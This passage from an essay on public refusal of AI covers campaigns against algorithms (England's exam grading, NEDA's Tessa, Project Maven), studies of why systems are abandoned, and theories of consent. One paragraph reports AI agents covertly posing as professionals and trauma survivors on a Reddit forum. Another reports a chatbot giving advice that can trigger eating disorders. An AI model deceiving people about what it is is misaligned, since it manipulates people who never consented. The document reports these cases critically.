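The order of events can also weaken a campaign's claim to have changed a decision. Pittsburgh began forecasting crime hotspots with university researchers in 2017 without telling the public. In June 2020 a student coalition gathered about 3,600 signatures against the programme, and the city replied that the pilot had already ended. If that is correct, the petition did not end the pilot, though it may well have contributed to the council's decision that September to ban predictive policing.

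Refusers may get all of what they wanted or only part of it. Critics of Apple's photo-scanning plan wanted the company to drop it, and it did. HireVue's critics got less, because the company removed facial analysis from its software but employers could still use the software to assess applicants.

A deployer's own explanation is useful, but few deployers give one. Johnson and colleagues found relatively few public statements of why owners had abandoned an algorithm, and those they found often cited harm. Organisations may also prefer to give a less embarrassing reason than the real one. When Stanford University took down its demonstration of Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for misinformation, its stated reasons included running costs. Cost may have been a real reason, or just an easier one to admit. Internal emails and answers under questioning are better evidence than a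 press statement.

The strongest evidence would come from comparing similar places or products that did and did not face refusal. Sociologists could make this kind of comparison for the American civil rights movement because Black students held sit-ins at segregated lunch counters in some southern cities but not others in 1960. They could also account for local conditions that made both protest and desegregation more likely. None of the three studies of algorithms makes such a comparison.

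### How a campaign unfolds

Johnson and colleagues collected 40 cases in which people campaigned to get rid of an algorithm, 16 of them outside the United States. They found the cases by searching research articles, the web and incident databases, which collect reports of harm linked to algorithms, and by consulting experts. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems by the time of writing. This share can't be read as a success rate, because the researchers chose cases for their variety and for having enough public documentation to reconstruct a timeline.

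They describe six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing:

- **Discovery.** People learn that an algorithm exists or that it does harm.
- **Diagnosis.** Critics test it, or request records about how it was designed.
- **Dissemination.** They spread the criticism through the press, social media or protest.
- **Dialogue.** The owner responds, by denying the problem or acknowledging it.
- **Decision.** The owner or a public authority decides whether to keep, repair or abandon the algorithm.
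- **Death.** The owner winds it down and deals, or fails to deal, with its effects.

In May 2023, NPR reported that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and that it planned to direct people to its chatbot, Tessa, instead. Tessa had already been running for 15 months. Five days after the report, an activist posted screenshots in which Tessa gave advice that can trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A NEDA vice-president accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation. Two days after the post, the charity announced that it would shut Tessa down. The campaign did not bring back the human helpline, which was what the staff had wanted.

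Consumer products like Tessa were generally shut down faster than government systems used on people who might not know about them. A chatbot is also easy to switch off, because little else depends on it. When courts struck down algorithms that allocated home care, by contrast, officials had to find another way to assess everyone who relied on that care.

Lawsuits could force an owner to stop using a system, but they were slow. Idaho residents sued in 2012 over a formula that had cut their disability care budgets. Their legal team spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time to reach a settlement. According to Pi and colleagues, the 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula, but a court held the state's health department in contempt in March 2025 because it still had not done so.

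### When organisations abandon AI, and why

Public campaigns are only one reason developers and deployers abandon AI systems. Chappidi and Singh looked for others in the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the field that records the developer's or deployer's response. They found 143 entries and excluded 52 that did not involve AI or were not true abandonments, leaving 91.

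Organisations had already deployed the system in 85% of the 91 cases. Another 5% ended at the proposal stage and 5% during a pilot. About half involved stakeholder feedback, a category broader than refusal that includes anger on social media, criticism from experts and advocacy groups, and investigative journalism. Many cases had several causes. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 cases, legal concerns in about two-fifths and technical problems in roughly a quarter.

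The repository exists to record controversies, so ethical concerns predictably dominate. A bigger problem is that the study counted feedback only for the abandoned systems. The published figures therefore can't show whether criticism makes abandonment more likely, because that depends on how common criticism was among the other 2,018 entries. If half of those entries had also drawn criticism, owners would have been no more likely to abandon criticised systems than the rest. If only a tenth had, owners would have abandoned about 19% of criticised systems but only 2% of the others.

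Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 people who commission, build or monitor AI, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been. The reasons were mostly practical. Of the 17 projects, 14 had run into development problems such as missing data or poor performance, and nine were short of money, time or expertise. One organisation gave up building its own language model partly because buying one was easier. Only three projects involved ethical concerns and one involved legal concerns. Eight involved stakeholder feedback, though in a workplace survey this can simply mean that the client did not want the product.

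The sample is tiny and came from professional networks. Still, its results are plausible, because teams have no reason to publicize a model they can't get to work. Technical and financial problems probably end many more AI projects than public refusal does, and end them earlier. By the time most people can refuse a system, it has overcome those problems and its owner has invested money and reputation in it.

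### Quick reversals

Pi and colleagues compared disputes that ended in different ways. They chose their 43 from 87 candidates in the AI Incident Database, earlier research and the news. By their coding, 16 of the disputes led to abandonment of the system, at least in part, while six brought only a symbolic change or none. Five factors shaped the outcome:

- whether people could point to a concrete harm and trace it to someone's decision
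- whether the challengers formed a coalition and attracted publicity
- what giving way would cost the institution, and whether it had an alternative
- whether a court or regulator could enforce a change
- how the challengers framed the problem, for instance as one unfair decision or as part of a wider pattern

Several of these favoured the students who opposed England's exam-grading algorithm in 2020. The pandemic had closed schools. Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results 'impossible task', says Ofqual chair* recounts that Ofqual, the exams regulator, first advised holding socially distanced exams, but the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, chose statistical grading. The model combined teachers' assessments with data such as schools' past results. On 13 August it lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted, and state schools fared worst. The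 prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust". Students protested and lawyers threatened to sue.

The reversal came four days after results day, according to UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020). Students received the grade their teachers had submitted, or the model's if that was higher. In Civil Service World's *Stats regulator to review Ofqual algorithm used to award A-Level grades*, Ofqual admitted that it had "caused real anguish and damaged public confidence".

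This case has unusually good evidence about causes because MPs questioned Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, two weeks later. Taylor said the fundamental mistake had been to believe that the grades "would ever be acceptable to the public" (Camden, FE Week). He also told the committee in writing that a better algorithm would not have been much more acceptable. This suggests that Ofqual gave way because people rejected the whole method, not because it had found a bug.

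But Taylor also described confusion inside government. PoliticsHome reports that he saw the situation "rapidly getting out of control" in the days after the results. The government had promised to accept grades from mock exams, then had Ofqual withdraw its guidance on which mocks counted. Taylor feared that ministers' policies would conflict with the regulator's legal duties. This confusion and the public anger both pushed towards the same decision.

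All four UK nations had used broadly similar methods, as the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* explains, and all four gave them up that August. Scotland's government reversed course on 11 August, two days before the English results came out. That made it much harder for ministers elsewhere to insist that their own model was fair, so the four reversals were not independent victories for students.

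Ofqual could switch to the teachers' grades quickly because it already had them on file. The switch raised the share of A-levels in England graded A or A* from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths, and universities had to find room for students they had turned down.

Stanford's hospital system could reverse its decision even more easily. In December 2020 it used a formula to decide which staff should get the first Covid-19 vaccines. The formula assigned only seven of the first 5,000 doses to residents, the junior doctors who were treating many of the patients. They protested, and within days Stanford apologised and let people decide the order instead. The harm was obvious, the residents knew whom to blame, and the hospital lost almost nothing by changing the list.

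Some quick reversals did not last. The South Korean company Scatter Lab took down its chatbot Lee-Luda about three weeks after launch, when users reported hateful remarks about gay and disabled people. The company released a new version in 2022.

### Demands that failed

São Paulo's metro had much more reason to resist pressure to drop facial recognition. Consumer groups challenged its cameras in 2022 and persuaded a judge to suspend them. In October a higher court lifted the suspension, citing an exemption for public security in Brazil's data protection law. The authorities also argued that abandoning the system would cost more than keeping it. Passengers had little leverage because most could not stop taking the metro to work.

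The best-known failure was an open letter of March 2023 organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. It asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, and newspapers around the world covered it. No leading laboratory paused, and one signatory, Elon Musk, founded an AI company that year.

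Pi and colleagues attribute both failures to two obstacles. Most of the harms had not yet happened, so they seemed less urgent and were harder to blame on anyone. The demands also threatened something central to the institution, such as public security in São Paulo or the commercial direction of the AI industry.

The second obstacle is more convincing. Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, stopped a data centre before it was built, San Francisco banned facial recognition partly as a precaution, and Apple's critics objected to scanning that had not begun. All three refusals worked before the harm had happened. Peculiar and San Francisco had officials who could say no, and Apple could drop the feature without hurting its main business. The pause letter had neither advantage, and most of its signatories had nothing to withhold from the laboratories. A laboratory that paused alone would also have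 fallen behind its rivals.

### A simple decision rule

As a rough, untested guide, a deployer changes course when it expects to lose more by continuing than by changing. Research on protest considers a similar pair of losses, those from the disruption protesters cause and those from conceding. *Dynamics of political protests* applies this pair to governments. King (2011) argues that disruption should matter especially in companies, where a few senior managers make the decisions.

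The expected loss includes departing customers and staff, legal penalties and damage to reputation, each multiplied by its probability. The cost of changing includes lost income, the price of a substitute and any penalty for breaking a contract. It should not include money already spent, because the deployer can't recover that either way, but officials defending an expensive system often mention it.

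Suppose a firm sells software that transcribes meetings, and it trains its AI on the recordings. Making the training opt-in would cost it $3 million a year, because it would have to buy other data. It has 200,000 small customers, each worth $100 a year in profit. One in 20 dislikes the training, and a fifth of those leave. The firm loses 2,000 customers and $200,000 a year in profit, far less than $3 million, so it keeps training on the recordings. Opt-in would break even only if the firm expected to lose 30,000 customers, or 15% of the total, without it.

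Now suppose the firm also supplies a hospital group worth $8 million a year. The group threatens to leave unless the training becomes opt-in, and the firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the threat is real. The expected loss is $4 million, so the firm makes the training opt-in. It would do so at any probability above 37.5%. Most of the 10,000 unhappy customers stayed, so they had less effect on the firm's decision than this one threat, which may be a bluff.

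The firm might find a cheaper option, however. If it could exclude the hospital group's recordings for $100,000, it would keep the contract and continue training on everyone else's. Deployers often make such concessions. After Arkansas's algorithm cut disabled people's home care, the state resisted wider changes but adjusted the care of individuals who sued. A powerful refuser helps other people only if the deployer has to change the product for everyone, as British supermarkets did when they removed genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand food.

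Here is how the rule does on one case of each kind of refusal.

| What people withheld | Case | Loss from continuing | Cost of changing | Result | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves | English patients who opted out over Palantir | Small, since the national opt-out did not cover the platform | High: replace a national system | The government extended the contract | Good |
| Money | QuitGPT | About 0.2% of revenue, plus unknown harm to reputation | Low: reword the limits on surveillance | OpenAI amended the contract | Uncertain |
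| Work | Google's Project Maven | About a dozen resignations, and perhaps more to come | High: give up a contract that managers expected to grow | Google did not renew | Poor |
| Permission | The data centre in Peculiar | Total: the developer could not apply to build | Find another site | The project ended there | Good, but trivial |

The rule doesn't explain Maven well. It fits only if managers feared losing many more AI specialists than the dozen who resigned. They may have, but no public figure shows it. For QuitGPT, both sides of the comparison are too uncertain for the rule to predict anything. Anyone can make the rule fit afterward by assuming a large enough hidden loss, but that assumption could make it fit any outcome, so it wouldn't explain why a company decided as it did.

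It also leaves out persuasion. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces. The company acknowledged the concern at once, had its own researchers test the algorithm, and stopped using it the following year, although few users had threatened to leave. Some of Google's managers may likewise have come to agree that the company should not work on drone footage.

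The rule makes two other simplifications that matter. It adds all losses together, which implies that enough bad publicity can make up for a missing legal power, but Pi and colleagues found that a strong coalition could not substitute for a body able to enforce the result. European regulators have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI several times, but it has largely avoided paying because it is based in the United States and has no assets in the EU. The rule also assumes one decision-maker, but in Denver the council and the mayor disagreed, and in England the regulator and the education secretary faced different losses.

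### What incident records miss

All three studies rely heavily on incident databases, which depend on what journalists cover and volunteers submit. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) warns that only a very small fraction of incidents reported in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and almost all of those come from reports in English. The number of reports attached to an incident does not measure public anger, because one prolific volunteer often submits many of them.

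*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that such records favour sudden, alarming events that end up in court. Slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a single event to report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) shows how much incident records can miss. It searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two incidents among American users in 2024. It estimates that there were about 2.4 million such conversations that year. The estimate is extrapolated from OpenAI's figures and could be far out, but not by enough to close the gap.

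Records of refusal campaigns probably make public pressure look more effective than it is, because a campaign that forces a reversal gets a second round of news stories, while one that fails may get none. The records also miss some successes, such as when a large customer complains privately and the developer drops a feature before launch.

Companies' securities filings are unlikely to show why they withdrew a product. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that would matter to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% of all the incidents led to a revised filing that mentioned them. Half involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident.

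The three studies are also not independent of one another. Pi and colleagues took some of their candidates, including the English grading algorithm and Tessa, from Johnson and colleagues' 40 campaigns, and Jatinder Singh is an author of both 2026 papers. Johnson and colleagues write that highly visible criticism was "significantly more likely" to get a timely response, but they based this on reading case histories, not on a statistical test. As with the boycotts that newspapers covered, whatever attracted the publicity may also have prompted the response.

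Refusal may also affect decisions about systems that nobody has proposed yet. After the exam protests, the Office for Statistics Regulation said it was concerned that fear of a backlash had made public bodies less willing to use statistical models. It did not present this as a measured effect. If it is right, the students' protest also stopped some models too early for them to appear in a database, and may have deterred officials from using useful models as well as bad ones.

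## Whether refusal shows that the public has not consented

São Paulo's metro kept its facial recognition cameras after consumer groups challenged them, but that does not mean the passengers had agreed to them. People can fail to stop a system and still complain that nobody asked them. Some critics of AI go further and treat refusal itself as evidence that the public has not consented. Their argument has four premises:

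1. Anyone who imposes serious risks or decisions on people needs their consent.
2. Using AI, or living with it, counts as consent only if people are informed and can decline at reasonable cost.
3. For much AI, people are not informed or cannot decline at reasonable cost.
4. Widespread refusal is evidence of this.

The critics conclude that much AI deployment lacks the consent it needs. The first three premises are enough for that conclusion, provided nobody has consented in some other way. Refusal only adds evidence, so the argument can also apply to a system that nobody has refused. For example, Pittsburgh residents could not object to the city's crime forecasts at first, because the city had not told them about the forecasts.

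### Consent to shared risks

The claim that imposing a risk requires consent is most convincing when the risk falls on one person. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who says no, even if the operation would help. But many technological risks fall on whole groups. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts societal risks, such as those from a natural gas facility, with individual risks, such as those from a fatty diet, which people choose more freely.

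If a shared risk needed everyone's consent, any one person could veto it. Suppose 500 people live near a proposed data centre and each has an independent 1% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, gives this veto power as one reason why informed consent, a standard rule in medical research, is hard to apply to new technology. A veto would not always protect people, since one resident could use it to stop a clean power station from replacing a dirty one.

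John Locke faced the same problem in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that nobody can come under a government's power without consenting to it. But he thought that illness, business and differences of opinion would make it "next to impossible" to get everyone's agreement to every later decision, and that a community that required it would soon break up. He therefore argued that people who join a community agree to accept the majority's decisions.

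In *Consent* (1998), an article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher A. John Simmons points out that a majority's authority seems to depend on each member's earlier, personal agreement to be bound by it. A town council at least governs a defined community, but the people a popular AI model affects live in many countries and have never formed a body whose majority could bind them all.

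Another approach is to ask whether an arrangement is fair to each person it puts at risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Drivers put pedestrians at risk, for example, but pedestrians also depend on ambulances and delivery vans. Residents of Memphis who fear pollution from xAI's gas turbines could reasonably ask what they get in return.

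The first premise is also too strong for decisions about people. Courts sentence people and tax offices assess them without their consent. These institutions must instead have legal authority, give reasons and allow appeals. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes similar standards for AI: the public should help write the rules, officials should give reasons that ordinary people can understand, and decisions should be open to effective review. Many philosophers also deny that authority always needs consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses five views of what makes political authority legitimate, and the view that it requires the subjects' consent is only one of them.

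Majority approval is more persuasive when people can judge each use of AI separately. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) develops a mathematical model for deriving a society's consent from individual consent. One of its principles is that an option should not receive society's consent if only a few people consent to it, however popular the other options are. Suppose that, of 100 residents, 80 approve of their council using AI to translate leaflets and 8 approve of it using AI to score benefit claims. A single vote on both uses might pass, but under this principle the council could not claim consent for the scoring.

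The first premise would therefore be more defensible if it required deployers to get a person's consent only when that person can decline without stopping everyone else. Even then, the law could require participation for a good reason. When a risk is unavoidably shared, the people exposed to it are owed a fair procedure and fair terms, but not an individual veto.

### When use counts as consent

Companies rarely ask the public whether it consents to AI, so much depends on what they can infer from people's conduct. Locke wrote that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory gives tacit consent to its laws, even by "travelling freely on the highway". By the same reasoning, anyone who uses a search engine has consented to the AI in it.

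Locke limited this kind of consent, however. He held that the obligation it creates "begins and ends with the enjoyment", and that living quietly under a country's laws does not make someone a permanent member of it. If the same limits apply to AI, a customer who stops using a chatbot no longer consents, even though the developer may keep a model it trained on her conversations.

David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country does not show consent to its government. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot freely choose to leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who would have to "leap into the ocean, and perish" to escape the captain's authority. He added that people can consent tacitly only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. His best example of tacit consent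 was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws.

Someone who reads about a chatbot and signs up resembles Hume's foreigner, who knows a country's laws before settling there. The woman who found an AI assistant switched on in her email was more like his passenger, who was carried onto a ship while asleep. But she could turn the assistant off, while the passenger would drown if he left the ship. An employee whose firm makes everyone use AI is somewhere between the two.

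Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, accepts that silence can be genuine consent. His example is a chairman who tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks for objections. If nobody speaks, they have all agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons requires five conditions:

- The person knows what is happening and that the situation calls for consent or objection.
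- There is a reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to do it.
- The person knows when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences.

Board members' silence would not count as consent if they could object only by cutting off an arm, but it would if they were merely nervous about speaking up or worried that the chairman would not give them a lift to the station.

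Philosophers disagree about how much people can stand to lose by declining before their consent stops being voluntary. The political theorist Joseph Tussman, whom Simmons discusses, argued that an unpleasant alternative does not make a choice involuntary, and that those who think it does are confusing convenience with necessity. Simmons replies that people who emigrate can lose their home, family and friends, which they may value above everything else. Applied to AI, Tussman's argument is convincing for a customer who stays with ChatGPT to keep her saved conversations, but weak for someone who would lose a job by refusing.

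Simmons also separates consent from approval. Consent is an act that gives someone else a right, while approval is an attitude. A person can consent to something she dislikes, or approve of something she was never asked about. He thinks earlier writers often confused the two, for example by treating a vote as consent to the whole political system, when many voters don't intend it that way.

Some philosophers find his account too strict. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* gives the example of a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. A visitor may go in simply to enjoy herself, without thinking about taking on an obligation. Raz requires only that people believe that their action will change what someone else may do, that it will do so because they believe this, and that observers will understand it that way. On this view, a user who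 clicks "accept" to get a document summarised could consent. But a job applicant who does not know that software is reading his application does not meet even Raz's looser conditions.

Informing people is a harder problem. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that AI's complexity makes fully informed consent practically impossible, because no form could list every way a person might appear in future generated images. This sets the standard too high, since patients can consent to an operation without knowing everything that could go wrong. People can accept an uncertainty if they know roughly how large it is. Their consent is more convincing if they can also withdraw it, but a developer cannot fully offer this if it cannot remove their photographs from a trained model.

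### Which AI people can decline

Seven in ten respondents in the King's survey thought avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible, but the difficulty varies greatly between uses. Simmons's conditions can be condensed into three questions:

| Use of AI | Do people know they have a choice? | Can they easily say no? | What could it cost them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot they sign up for | Usually | Yes | Little, unless work or study depends on it |
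| Summaries in a search engine | Often | Partly | Some convenience |
| Software that screens job applicants | Often not | Rarely | The job |
| Software that checks benefit claims | Often not | Hardly ever | The income they live on |

When Google began putting AI-written summaries above its search results in 2024, it gave users no setting to turn them off completely. They could scroll past a summary, choose a view that showed only links, or use another search engine. All of these take little effort, so the complaint is mainly that Google did not ask first.

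Job applicants have less choice. A New York City law in force since 2023 requires employers to tell applicants in advance if they use certain automated hiring tools and to explain how to request an alternative, but it does not require them to provide one. An applicant may therefore know about the software and be able to refuse it only by withdrawing their application.

Welfare claimants may not know that a system is using their data, and may have no practical way to avoid it. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from several agencies and identify people who might be committing benefit fraud, but did not notify them individually. Claimants could hardly have given up the benefits they lived on to avoid it. A court in The Hague stopped SyRI in 2020, ruling that the law behind it did too little to protect private life.

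Some people don't know they are dealing with AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an unauthorised experiment in which AI agents covertly took part in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some of the agents posed as professionals or as people with traumatic experiences. Members objected that they had not given informed consent and that the forum banned undisclosed automation. People who did not know about the experiment could not have consented to it by staying silent, on any of the accounts above.

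The third premise is therefore true of much AI in hiring and welfare, and of covert AI, but mostly false of chatbots that people seek out. Kate Devlin, quoted by King's College London, suggests that people should have a say in when and in what form others use AI on them, and should be able to opt out "where it matters". By that standard, a jobseeker needs an alternative more urgently than someone searching online.

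### What a refusal is evidence of

A successful refusal can weaken the case that people have no choice. People who cancelled ChatGPT in a few seconds showed how easy it was to leave. Better evidence comes from people who tried to refuse and couldn't, such as English patients who registered an opt-out over Palantir but stayed on its NHS platform. Whether people managed to refuse is therefore more informative than how many tried.

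What a refusal shows also depends on the motive. Some people refuse AI because they find its writing dull, and some QuitGPT supporters preferred a rival company. A publisher that blocks crawlers to get a higher licence fee is bargaining over the price. These refusals show that someone declined a particular offer, but not that they object to AI in general or that anyone imposed it on other people.

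Refusers may also be misinformed, but a mistaken refusal still withholds consent. A patient who turns down an operation because of a false rumour has not consented to it. A company might reply that people would agree if they understood the facts. This appeals to hypothetical consent, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts as real consent only in cases such as treating an unconscious patient who would have agreed if able. In other cases, the appeal is an argument that the arrangement is good. Members of the public can answer for themselves, so the company can explain the facts and ask them.

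Experts who dismiss the public as ignorant may also be missing part of the risk. Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for a non-expert, the chance that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk from a complex technology. He regards a wide gap between expert and public opinion as a sign of failure in how society divides intellectual work. The fault could lie with either side, or with whoever was supposed to inform them.

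Silence is at least as ambiguous as refusal. People may accept AI because they like it, or because they have given up. Hume describes how a conquered nation at first obeys a new ruler from "fear and necessity", then gradually comes to see the ruler's family as lawful. If people grow used to AI over the next decade, their later acceptance will not prove that they consent to it now.

Michael Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, interprets Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. An open refusal would presumably rebut it for the person who refuses, but not for a neighbour who says nothing. If a third of the neighbours objected when asked, though, it would no longer be reasonable to presume that the silent ones agreed.

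*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* treats legitimacy as people's own judgement that power over them is exercised rightfully. Refusal is more directly relevant to legitimacy in this sense, because people who reject a system as wrongful are withholding that judgement, whether or not they ever had a formal chance to consent.

### Informed refusal

In *Informed Refusal*, the American sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2016) argues that the usual idea of informed consent is biased towards yes, because it links giving people information with getting their permission. Patients may also take a request as advice to agree. In one study she cites, 38% of patients in clinical trials said they had joined to comply with their doctor's request. Informed refusal instead means giving people information while expecting that they may well say no.

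Her clearest example of a false choice is a British border project from 2009. Officials who doubted an asylum seeker's story could ask for saliva, hair and nail samples, which they used to guess the person's origins. The project's deputy director wrote that everyone would give samples voluntarily. But the official instructions let staff count a refusal against an applicant's credibility if there was also other compelling evidence. Geneticists objected that DNA cannot establish nationality. Asylum seekers risked deportation and could not safely test the rules by refusing, so advocates and scientists had to object for them.

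Benjamin concludes that institutions should build in support for refusal rather than leave it to people who are already vulnerable. For AI hiring software, this would mean telling applicants what the software assesses and offering them a human reviewer who works as quickly and takes them as seriously. The employer could not record a request for that reviewer as a sign that the applicant had something to hide. It would also have to consult likely applicants before buying the software, while their objections could still affect the purchase.

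This would cost money, and some employers adopted screening software because they had too many applications to read. Informed refusal is also better suited to decisions about individuals than to shared risks, because a resident can't refuse a data centre's exhaust fumes for herself alone. Benjamin does not treat every refusal as good. She notes that people can refuse only what someone has offered them, and that marginalised groups often suffer both neglect and unwanted attention.

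### Free, prior and informed consent

Indigenous peoples have a collective version of the right to be asked. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, calls on governments to consult them through their own representative institutions to obtain their "free, prior and informed consent" on matters including projects that affect their land. "Free" rules out coercion, "prior" means before the government approves a project, and "informed" means that the people understand what it involves. The declaration is not a binding treaty, and many governments interpret the consent provision as a duty to seek agreement that does not give Indigenous peoples a veto.

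One of Benjamin's cases illustrates why individual consent may not be enough. In 2010 scientists published the genomes of several Khoisan people from southern Africa, with each person's consent and approval from ethics committees. San leaders objected that the researchers had bypassed their councils, and that elders with little schooling could not have understood such a complex project without help. The San as a whole had an interest because the research described them as a group, including as "hunter-gatherers", a label that carries stigma.

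In the other case, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood hoping to learn why diabetes had become so deadly among them. Scientists then used the samples for research the consent forms had not specified. A Havasupai delegation eventually went to Arizona State University and took the blood home.

For AI, this standard would require a developer to seek agreement from an Indigenous people's own institutions before building a data centre on its land or training a speech model on recordings of its language. Consent to one use would not cover others, so a company would need fresh agreement before selling a voice assistant based on recordings made for a dictionary. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wanted speech recognition for the Māori language but refused to hand over its recordings, and instead kept control of them and used them to build the technology.

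One problem with the standard is that councils may not represent everyone, and a council's yes could override members who object. The standard also gives little support to a general right of local veto. Indigenous peoples claim a say as political communities that existed before the surrounding state, as the Mohawks whom Simpson studied do. Often they also claim it because the state took their land. A suburb may have good objections to a data centre, but it usually has no comparable claim.

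### New technology as a social experiment

Van de Poel's alternative to individual consent starts from the "control dilemma", which David Collingridge described in 1980. A new technology is easy to change, but by the time its social effects are known, it is often too entrenched to change easily. Van de Poel therefore proposes treating its introduction as an experiment on society, which should start small and satisfy sixteen conditions that he derives from the ethics of medical research. The right-hand column below applies these conditions to a hypothetical council that wants AI to flag suspicious benefit claims.

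| Condition | What the council would do |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about risks and benefits | Test the software on old claims first |
| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Count wrong flags without exposing claimants' files |
| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Decide in advance what error rate would end the trial |
| 4. Containment of risks | Never stop a payment because of a flag alone |
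| 5. Gradual scaling up | Start in one district |
| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | Sign a short contract |
| 7. No loss of resilience | Keep staff who can check claims by hand |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Show that the software might find fraud that staff miss |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Name the official who answers for mistakes |
| 10. Informed subjects | Tell claimants before it checks their claims |
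| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | Hold a vote of elected councillors |
| 12. Influence for the subjects | Let claimants help to design and evaluate the trial |
| 13. Freedom to withdraw | Offer a human check instead |
| 14. Protection of vulnerable people | Exclude claimants whom a delayed payment could endanger |
| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | Avoid testing only in poor neighbourhoods |
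| 16. Reversal of harm, or compensation | Repay money wrongly withheld and cover the resulting debts |

Van de Poel's conditions 10 to 13 replace informed consent. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger had earlier proposed letting a group that represents the affected people consent on their behalf. Van de Poel doubts that this solves the problem, because requiring unanimity would give every member a veto, while majority approval may no longer count as informed consent. He openly settles for democratic approval and relies on the other conditions to prevent a majority from sacrificing a few people for the general good.

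He describes the conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. The conditions can also conflict. For example, if claimants could withdraw from fraud checks completely, those committing fraud would leave first, so the council could only offer a different kind of check. It would be hard for some AI deployments to meet the conditions. A company that releases a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people in a few weeks is not scaling up gradually, and one that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take it back.

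### The case that the public has consented

Defenders of AI deployment can point out that more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and that most didn't have to start. Their behaviour may be better evidence of consent than a survey, where people can complain without giving anything up. This is a strong argument about chatbots, but it covers only what users choose. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe has not agreed to let AI judge her mortgage application, and she can't waive the rights of an illustrator whose pictures helped train ChatGPT.

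Voluntary use does not always show approval. In 2023 the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, the students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to give it up. Many used the app mainly because others did. Students and employees who use AI to keep up with their peers may be in the same position, though the experiment did not test chatbots.

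A second defence is that elected governments have authorised AI. The EU has passed a law that bans some uses and regulates others, and a voter who wants a stricter law can campaign for one. This is a good answer to anyone who claims a personal veto over shared risks, but Hume would have been cautious about calling such authorisation consent. He observed that after the English revolution of 1688 a "majority of seven hundred" had changed the monarchy for nearly ten million people. He thought most of them accepted the change willingly, but had not been given a choice.

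Authorisation also has to be specific enough to cover the system being deployed. Many governments have not banned a given AI product, but inferring approval from that is the same mistake as inferring consent from silence. Even a specific law may not be enough, since the court struck down the one the Dutch parliament had passed for SyRI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that democratic consent includes the power to revoke it. On this view, people need a way to raise problems together once a system is in use, and their complaints must be able to affect what happens next.

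Governments could reply that most laws also lack the consent the critics demand. Simmons himself concludes that very few people have consented to their government, expressly or tacitly. If that doesn't make every tax and traffic law illegitimate, a lack of consent can't by itself make AI illegitimate. Hume likewise thought that government must have other foundations because consent was so rare, though he called consent the "best and most sacred" one. The governments' reply refutes the claim that deployment without consent is always wrong. But deployers then need some other justification, and a private company can't simply use the one that applies to a democratic state.

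One possible justification is fair play, the idea that people who accept the benefits of a cooperative scheme should do their part. John Rawls, whose account Simmons discusses, applied it to just and mutually beneficial schemes that work only if nearly everyone cooperates. English patients benefit from research on other people's records, so they might seem to owe researchers the use of their own. But medical research appears to work well enough without the 5.62% who have opted out, so the duty is weak. A duty to provide data to a company that trains a commercial product is weaker still, because the product's users have not organised a scheme among themselves.

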